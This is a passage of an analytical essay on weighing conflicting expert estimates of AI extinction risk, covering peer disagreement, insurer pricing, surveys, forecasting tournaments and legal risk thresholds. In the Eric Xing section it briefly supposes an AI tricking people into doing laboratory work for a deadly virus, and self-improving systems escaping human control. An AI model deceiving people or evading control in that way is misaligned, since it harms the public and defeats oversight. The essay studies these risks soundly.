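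Several readers sided with the journalist and blamed the cosmologist's numbers. He had treated 1% as a way of saying "I don't know", but it is a definite claim, and much higher than anything he believed. His lower limit was also arbitrary. If he had used the same method with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the average would have been about 1 in 2,300, and it approaches zero as the limit falls. Another reader thought the headline should have said that an expert sees a 1% chance that we live in a world where the risk is high, and that it would be sensible to find out whether we do.

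The 2% weight in the argument about AI could have the same defect. Suppose 51 prophets each announce that the world will certainly end, and each names a different day. If an outsider gives every prophet a weight of at least 2%, her credences add up to at least 102%, but at most one of the prophets can be right, so the total can't exceed 100%. She therefore can't be required to give a minimum weight to everyone who confidently predicts doom. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar point with a confident forecast of an alien landing.

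In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price considers a related objection, Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, then anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that this is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But the prophets' claimed probabilities aren't tiny either. The weight such claims deserve depends on the reasons behind them. Ord and colleagues make a similar point: nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world.

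### What an outsider can learn from a dispute

Philosophers have studied what people should do when they disagree with a *peer*, someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as they are. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. But Thomas Kelly has argued that a person who reasoned correctly from the evidence may keep more of her confidence.

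An outsider to the AI debate is like a waiter who overhears the two friends' answers but hasn't seen the bill. She has no calculation of her own, so she can't use Kelly's defence. If the waiter knows nothing else about the friends, she should trust them about equally. By that standard, giving a qualified pessimist's view 2% weight is very little.

But she may not think the experts are equally reliable. Elga, whose two bets came up earlier, thinks the weight you give someone's opinion should depend on how reliable you would have expected them to be on that kind of question. He notes that in disputes such as the one over abortion, the two sides disagree about so many connected questions that neither regards the other as a peer. Similarly, someone who thinks language models understand nothing will already doubt the judgment of a person who expects the models to take over. An outsider with no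 opinion on these connected questions has less reason to discount either side.

Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice should choose between two experts whose arguments she can't assess. He suggested looking at their credentials, track records and possible biases, at how well each answers the other, and at whether other experts agree. For AI these criteria don't help much. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is at least a thousand times LeCun's, but the two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and neither has a record of predicting extinctions.

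Counting how many experts hold a view can also mislead, as with the colleagues who all took their 20% figure from the same report. Goldman points out that a second believer adds no evidence if he would have believed whatever the first one did.

Shared sources weaken the small-weight argument less than they weaken an average, because the argument requires only one pessimist, but that is also a flaw in it. If one specialist in a thousand badly misjudges any given speculative danger, about five people in a field of 5,000 will think a harmless technology is deadly, so an outsider learns little from discovering that such people exist. She learns more if a quarter of the field is worried, though not as much if worried people are more likely to enter the field.

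Experts who are optimistic about AI may not have looked at the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. This may mean that they would worry more if they knew more, but people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to study it. Temperament may also play a part. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants in a long-run forecasting tournament who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons.

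If experts disagree because nobody knows, an outsider might set their estimates aside and return to what she would have believed without them. That probability could be tiny, because most disasters people can imagine never happen. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. titotal calls this mistake humility bias, and someone who out of modesty gives every pessimist a 2% chance of being right may be making it too.

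Ed's mistake is ignoring geologists' record of past eruptions. No comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than people, so it is unclear what starting point an outsider should return to. Disagreement also doesn't cancel what the experts have noticed. If two mechanics inspect a car and disagree about whether its brakes will fail, the driver shouldn't go back to the failure rate for cars in general. Doing so might be reasonable if neither mechanic had ever seen brakes of that type, which is roughly the position sceptics think AI experts are in.

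Interested parties can also create disagreement on purpose. For decades, tobacco companies funded research that helped sustain doubt about whether smoking caused cancer. A rule that disagreement makes a risk substantial would have thwarted them, since doubt would not have cleared cigarettes. But the rule would reward the opposite tactic. A coal company could hire one physicist to announce a 90% chance that fusion reactors will destroy the Earth, and fusion would then count as a substantial risk. The gatekeeper proposed earlier for ranges of probabilities could exclude the physicist for bad reasoning, but then the judgment would depend on the quality of the reasoning rather than on disagreement alone.

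### How insurers price disagreement

People who price risks for a living have to deal with conflicting estimates. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 professionals at American insurance companies, most of them actuaries, for the lowest yearly premium they would charge to insure a house against 100,000 dollars of damage, leaving out administrative costs. Two modelling firms supplied the probability. Sometimes both firms said 1%, sometimes both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and sometimes one firmly said 0.5% and the other 2%. Each insurer saw all three situations, each with a different hazard. The average premiums for a one-year contract were:

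| What the two firms said | Fire | Flood | Hurricane | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both said 1% | $1,137 | $1,342 | $1,369 | $1,281 |
| Both said 0.5% to 2% | $1,614 | $1,620 | $1,549 | $1,596 |
| One said 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,479 | $1,758 | $1,765 | $1,668 |

(These are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers.)

Compared with when the firms agreed on 1%, insurers charged 25% more when the firms agreed on a range and 30% more when the firms contradicted each other. The difference between 25% and 30% could easily be due to chance. Insurers seemed to worry more about conflict than about a shared range when the risk was a flood or hurricane, and less when it was a fire, but only the result for fires was statistically significant.

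Averaging may explain much of the increase. The mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer with no aversion to uncertainty would charge 25% more than at 1%. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the average expected loss from each premium, and still found a larger markup when the probability was uncertain. But they subtracted 1,125 dollars instead of the correct 1,250. With the correction, the average markup is about 820 dollars for conflicting estimates and 860 for a shared range, compared with 632 for a known probability. Some aversion to uncertainty seems to remain, though less than they reported.

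When the firms agreed on a precise probability of fire, every insurer thought them competent, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. With hurricanes, disagreement barely affected how competent the firms seemed, and about half of the insurers found it odd when both firms gave the same exact figure. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and expect experts to agree about them. Nobody should expect AI specialists to agree, so an outsider can't infer from their disagreement that some of them are incompetent.

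Two later experiments in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) found that people's attitudes to ambiguity when choosing between bets also affect how they combine other people's beliefs. All this evidence describes behaviour without showing that the behaviour is right. An insurer may raise a premium because one bad year could ruin the company, even though that doesn't make a flood more likely. Insurers could also all be making the same mistake. Even if their markup were right to copy, it would do little to settle whether the risk from AI is substantial, since adding 30% to an estimate of 0.1% gives 0.13%.

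### From disagreement to a verdict

Disagreement by itself doesn't make a risk substantial, or the prophets and the hired physicist would succeed. But it is evidence that a risk may be substantial, and for AI that evidence is fairly strong. The worried experts include some of the most respected people in the field, there are too many of them to dismiss as a few eccentrics, and they can explain how the disaster would happen. An outsider who knows only this would find it hard to defend giving the 90% expert a weight of less than a few percent. That is enough to meet a threshold of 1%. To meet a threshold of 5%, she would have to give that expert a weight of at least 5.6%, and it is much less clear that the evidence requires this.

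Besides assigning weights, an outsider can study the arguments. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Climate change had always worried him more, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about extinction from AI than about climate change. So he started reading, and found that the other side had answered his old objections long ago.

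A developer has less excuse than Gowers had for not knowing the arguments. She may have good reasons to give the pessimists very little weight, perhaps because she has found a mistake in their reasoning. But she knows what they say, and on Johnson's reading of the Code this is among the circumstances known to her. If the threshold is 1%, then to call the risk insubstantial she would have to be about 99% sure that the expert who puts it at 90% is wrong, and be able to explain why.

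## Rejecting the estimates as too unreliable, and what surveys and forecasting records show

A developer who has to explain why the 90% expert is wrong might reply that there is nothing to refute, because all five of the panel's estimates are only guesses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this position in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued it in 2026 on their website, Normal Tech, because talk of P(doom) was influencing politicians more than ever. They added that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

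Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on probabilities of extinction. They approve of forecasting in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises an expert panel that makes predictions about AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, people would ask for evidence before taking the figure seriously. They think a P(doom) deserves the same scrutiny but seldom gets it, because people tend to find a risk more credible once it has a number.

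### Cases, theories and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can count how often the event happened in similar cases, deduce the probability from a theory people trust, or ask the sceptic to rely on her judgment.

To price a driver's policy, insurers count accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Nobody can say exactly which drivers are similar enough, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution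 and accidents with mass deaths. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much less certain than those about asteroids, and their estimates don't show how likely people are to lose control of AI.

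The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. Carlsmith's six premises wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because the probability of each premise is also a judgment. They read the reasons participants in a large forecasting tournament gave for their estimates, and found the sort of speculation anyone might come up with. One idea was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

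### Why a good record proves little here

A forecaster with a good record could ask people to trust her without an explanation. But somebody who predicts elections well hasn't shown any skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI extinction. They add that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks. Two common ways to score a forecast *p* are

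$$\text{log score} = \begin{cases} \ln p & \text{if the event happens} \\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases} \qquad \text{Brier score} = (p-o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Higher log scores and lower Brier scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. The first forecaster's log score is worse by only 0.01. A single 70% forecast that turns out wrong costs 1.2.

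Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, but one never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, reliably telling which is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration of small probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is too strong in general, because we can check a forecaster's estimates for unlikely events separately. If she gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her estimates were probably too high, since there would be only a 5% chance of that if they were right. But there aren't 300 events resembling extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about that case.

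They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring could also push estimates up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score. They argue that someone with a wide range of estimates should therefore report one near the top.

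This last argument is weaker than the others. As they acknowledge in a footnote, a forecaster gets the best log score on average by reporting the mean of her range. If she thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right, she should report about 5%. That is far above her lower figure, but it is her actual probability, for the same reason as in the bag of balls example.

### What a government owes its citizens

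Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, a minister who stops companies from releasing their models openly has to justify the decision to the people who lose by it, and a forecaster's estimate that the risk is 10% is a weak justification.

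They therefore want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably make extinction *more* likely. They support policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. A duty to report serious accidents might be an example. They also want governments to respond more readily to new evidence, and they favour forecasts that people can check, such as predictions of AI's effects on jobs.

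They put the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict AI to show that the danger is large, whereas Price put it on anyone who dismisses the danger to show that it is tiny. They even set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because the high estimates are the ones people use to justify restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about what a state may force people to do, and they allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But a developer who trains a powerful system exposes other people to whatever risk there is, even though she doesn't govern them, and those people can also ask her for reasons. If she can't explain why the risk is only 0.1%, their complaint is at least as good as that of a company whose product the government bans because of an unexplained estimate of 10%.

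The principle would help her if the state tried to punish her for recklessness. Prison limits freedom much more than a licensing rule does, and a jury that convicted her because of the median answer in a survey would be relying on a belief that reasonable people reject.

### Whether ignorance makes a risk small

Someone who rejects all the estimates still has to decide what to do about AI, and may act as if the risk were zero. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the argument that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Uncertainty about AI doesn't show that the risk is low, just as not knowing what is in an unlabelled bottle doesn't show that it is safe to drink.

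It would also be a mistake to treat ignorance as proof of danger, because almost every new experiment would then count as a substantial risk, as it did under the Plausibility test. Geoffrey Hinton has called such estimates wild guesses but still takes the danger seriously. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade doesn't seem unreasonable.

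Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that the risk is zero or that governments should do nothing. But one of their readers asked how they could be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also thought that good policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. That seems right, because testing a policy only against the case where the risk is negligible assumes that the sceptics are correct.

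Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", Scripps News reported in September 2026.

No single outcome can disprove a probability between 0 and 1. Humanity surviving the century wouldn't refute the expert who put the risk of extinction at 20%, and extinction wouldn't strictly refute the one who put it at 0.1%. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies to reassuring estimates as well as alarming ones. But people can test some of the steps that might lead to extinction.

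Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a deadly virus. He compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole build collapse. He also points out that designs for chemical weapons are available online, but controls on supplies have kept the weapons rare. He thinks legislators need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that an AI could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Researchers can investigate both claims, for instance by checking how often AI helps untrained volunteers complete harmless laboratory tasks.

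Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks ruling out viruses and stolen nuclear weapons wouldn't make people safe, because a system that improved itself would find methods nobody has imagined. He may be right, but Khlaaf's criticism applies most strongly to his argument, since no experiment on a particular method could count against it. Researchers would have to test its premise that systems will be able to improve themselves enough to find such methods.

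### What researchers say when asked

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply ask researchers for probabilities and report the combined results. Such surveys show whether worry about extinction is confined to a few people, but they can't show how likely extinction is.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected its latest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

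The group asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania gives the lower quartile as 1% and the upper quartile as 25%.

A response rate of 10% leaves a lot of room for bias. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which reported the previous round's results, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey. In the latest round, about 760 people gave a probability of at least 10%. In the worst case, nobody who ignored the email would have done so, and those 760 would be only about 4% of the people invited. We therefore can't infer from the survey what a typical researcher thinks, but it does show that hundreds of published researchers consider the risk large.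 Portfolio adds that people at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

Few researchers seem to treat extinction as their main worry. In the same survey, 83% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible with a median of 10%, just as a family can worry mostly about the rent and still think a fire likely enough to buy a smoke alarm.

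Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had an equally low response rate, with 111 of 1,090 people answering. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, presumably because they think the warnings are exaggerated but the danger is still too large to ignore.

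Field's results also differed widely between groups. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average response to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

### What forecasters say after months of argument

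A survey respondent may spend a minute on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Some were experts on AI. Others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting things like elections and wars. The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, without including disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider this the best exercise of its kind, report the results:

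| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the institute offered money to those who persuaded others. In a follow-up study, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. (These are close to the figures Lohn used for his two groups.) Weeks of further discussion barely narrowed the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

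This counts against the idea that more discussion would produce a reliable number. It also suggests that the pessimists and sceptics did not disagree simply because one side had not heard the other's arguments.

The institute also questions a standing panel, the one Narayanan advises. The results of its survey of May and June 2026 are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It specified two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. If progress is rapid, AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The median answers of the AI experts were:

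| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Extinction within five years is one way this could happen, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability than the whole category.

### Different outcomes, dates and conditions

People confuse different outcomes when describing survey results, as they do with individual estimates. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described AI Impacts' median as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the researchers surveyed also counted futures in which people survive without control over their own affairs, so their median for extinction alone could be much lower.

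The word "catastrophe" causes bigger problems. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But the study counted losses of over 100 billion dollars as catastrophic even if nobody died. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Without a definition of catastrophe, one can't compare that result with estimates of extinction.

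The standing panel's estimates depend heavily on how the harm is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's experts gave a median probability of 62% that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs 100 billion dollars. The same experts' median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by that date was 1% or 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses.

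The estimates also depend on the period they cover. If progress is rapid, the panel's median rises from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. In the study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, the two groups' estimates for this century differed by more than a hundredfold. They were much closer when the institute asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with a median of about 30% for the sceptics and about 40% for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics apparently thought the danger was distant rather than dismissing it altogether. Whether that should reassure a developer depends on whether the systems she is building bring the danger closer.

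The conditions behind an estimate are easy to overlook. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Most people who give a number don't say what they assume about regulation. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that governments will step in and make AI safe, and a 10% chance of extinction if they don't. She will report an overall risk of 3%.

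A developer who intends to proceed without such rules can't rely on that 3%. Doing so would be like a man who has been drinking saying there is only a 1% chance that he will hit someone on the way home, because the chance would be 10% if he drove but his friends will almost certainly take his keys. If he finds the keys and drives, he is taking a 10% risk.

Some forecasts assume that somebody will intervene. The panel's median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died. In the study that IDM describes, experts gave lower estimates for all 24 risks when they assumed cost-effective safeguards, and only five estimates remained above 10%.

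Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers doubts that anyone can separate the danger of AI from the precautions against it. The danger from an asteroid can be estimated without considering attempts to deflect it. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concludes that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI.

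That conclusion goes too far, at least for judging a particular developer. She needs to know the risk of carrying out her own plan, given the safeguards she will actually have and a realistic view of what others will do, rather than how dangerous AI would be without any precautions. Her estimate should exclude the chance that somebody will stop her from carrying out the plan.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Everyone in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk of the same outcome by the same date, and the AI experts' upper quartile was still 48 times their lower quartile. A Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts also used one definition and one date. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, while others considered it low and the evidence very weak, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig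 AI-katastrof*. A third group said people know far too little to make an estimate, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

### Wording and the choice of respondents

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes AI Impacts for framing its question around extinction, because this promotes the idea the question is supposed to test. If so, different wording should change the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. This difference is noticeable but tiny compared with the disagreement among respondents. But every version mentioned such a disaster, so the comparison can't show how many people would have thought of it unprompted.

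Wording has a much larger effect on predictions of when AI will match people. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. Their date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

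This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If researchers give dates half a century apart for nearly the same event, they probably didn't derive either date from a worked-out model. A probability of extinction by 2100 depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, so it may be just as fragile, even if people give the same percentage every time they are asked.

Who is surveyed can affect the result more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The audience had chosen to attend, and their question referred to "unimpeded" progress, which may have led some of them to leave out future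 regulation.

Some results that look like independent confirmation probably aren't. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey question. Their answers clustered around 10%, and letting them reason for longer hardly changed this. Language models learn from text that includes reports of such surveys, so their agreement may be no better evidence than agreement among colleagues who all took their figure from one report.

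### How the tournament forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the tournament's forecasts of extinction yet, but participants also predicted how good AI would be at particular tasks by 2025. In 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI's abilities, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

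Superforecasters expected AI to be much less capable by now than it is, which is relevant to any developer who cites their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the extinction estimates at all to prefer those of the superforecasters, because experts on a subject usually predict less well than trained forecasters, but that reasoning turned out to be wrong for the speed of AI progress.

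In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The estimates can't have been very firmly grounded if they shifted by 12 years between the first two surveys.

However, people who underestimated AI's abilities didn't necessarily underestimate the chance that it kills everyone. The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how likely they thought extinction was. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that skill at one kind of forecast wouldn't carry over to the other. They also warned that tests of AI, such as exams, reveal little about its effects on the world. The record therefore doesn't justify replacing 0.38% with 3%, or 3% with 20%, on the ground that the people with the higher figure have proved to be better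 forecasters.

The events of the past few years may still give individual sceptics a reason to change their estimates. The standing panel's median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and used to give rapid progress a 10% chance. Her overall probability was 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. If recent events have led her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 30%, her overall probability becomes 4.4%. She would still be far from the people who say 20%, because they disagree with her mainly about what powerful AI would do.

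Better forecasting records will take time, and even simple questions can be awkward to score. Shortly after the panel's survey closed in June 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when a major government would restrict the *initial* release of a system. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released.

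For now, forecasters' records can't be used to defend either a developer's low estimate or her critics' high one. To defend hers, the developer would need an argument about why people would keep control of much more capable systems, and the tournament's questions about mathematics contests and benchmarks didn't test that.

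## How low the threshold is, and when the choice of probability changes the verdict

People who disagree about a risk's probability may still agree on whether it is substantial. If the threshold for a substantial risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the expert who estimates 0.1% and the expert who estimates 90% both put the risk above it, so a developer gains nothing by citing the lower estimate. The choice between two estimates changes the verdict only when the threshold falls between them. The Model Penal Code gives no number, but judges and safety regulators have had to decide how large a risk of death is too large, and some have given figures.

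### The benzene case

Benzene, a chemical in petrol, causes leukaemia at high doses. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, lowered the permitted concentration in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had shown any level to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as they feasibly could. Industry groups sued, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the rule was invalid (*Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*). Justice John Paul Stevens concluded that OSHA could regulate only "significant" risks and had to show that this risk was significant.

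Stevens gave two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer, the risk clearly isn't significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene will kill, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them the line falls, adding that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, so the examples carry limited authority.

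The disputed risk lay between them. An industry witness had calculated that existing levels of benzene would kill at most two workers out of about 30,000 every six years. That is a risk of 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Stevens did not say whether the risk was significant.

Stevens required OSHA to show that long-term exposure was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. A small chance of death was enough if it was probably as large as OSHA claimed. The trial court in *Hall*, by contrast, had wrongly required death itself to be more likely than not. Stevens also let OSHA make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection". Justice Lewis Powell, who did not join this part of the opinion, thought that OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion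 where no known method could produce a reasonable number.

### Aviation, nuclear power and the Trinity test

Regulators in some other industries set numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these two thresholds, the usual principle is that an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A risk in this range already calls for justification, so the lower threshold is the one that corresponds to a substantial risk.

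None of these limits covers extinction. The nearest precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

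There are good reasons to doubt this story, which is second-hand and dates from fourteen years after the test. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later denied that there was ever such a probability, because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. They compared the energy a reaction in the air would produce with the energy it would lose, which gives a margin of safety rather than a probability of disaster. At best, three in a million is evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted. That limit would also have been hard to meet. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the calculations, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have had to be below 0.3%.

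William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, also discusses the Trinity test in his 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*. He accepts the decision to go ahead because the evidence of safety was overwhelming. He isn't sure what probability of doom would have been too high, but thinks 1 in 1,000 probably would have been.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price takes his benchmark from commercial aviation. About 100,000 flights a day and an assumed three serious accidents a year give a rate of roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

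| Source of the figure | Probability | Unit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens, clearly not significant | 1 in a billion | One drink of water | One person's death |
| Stevens, may be significant | 1 in 1,000 | Regular exposure | One person's death |
| American aviation | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour | Loss of an aircraft |
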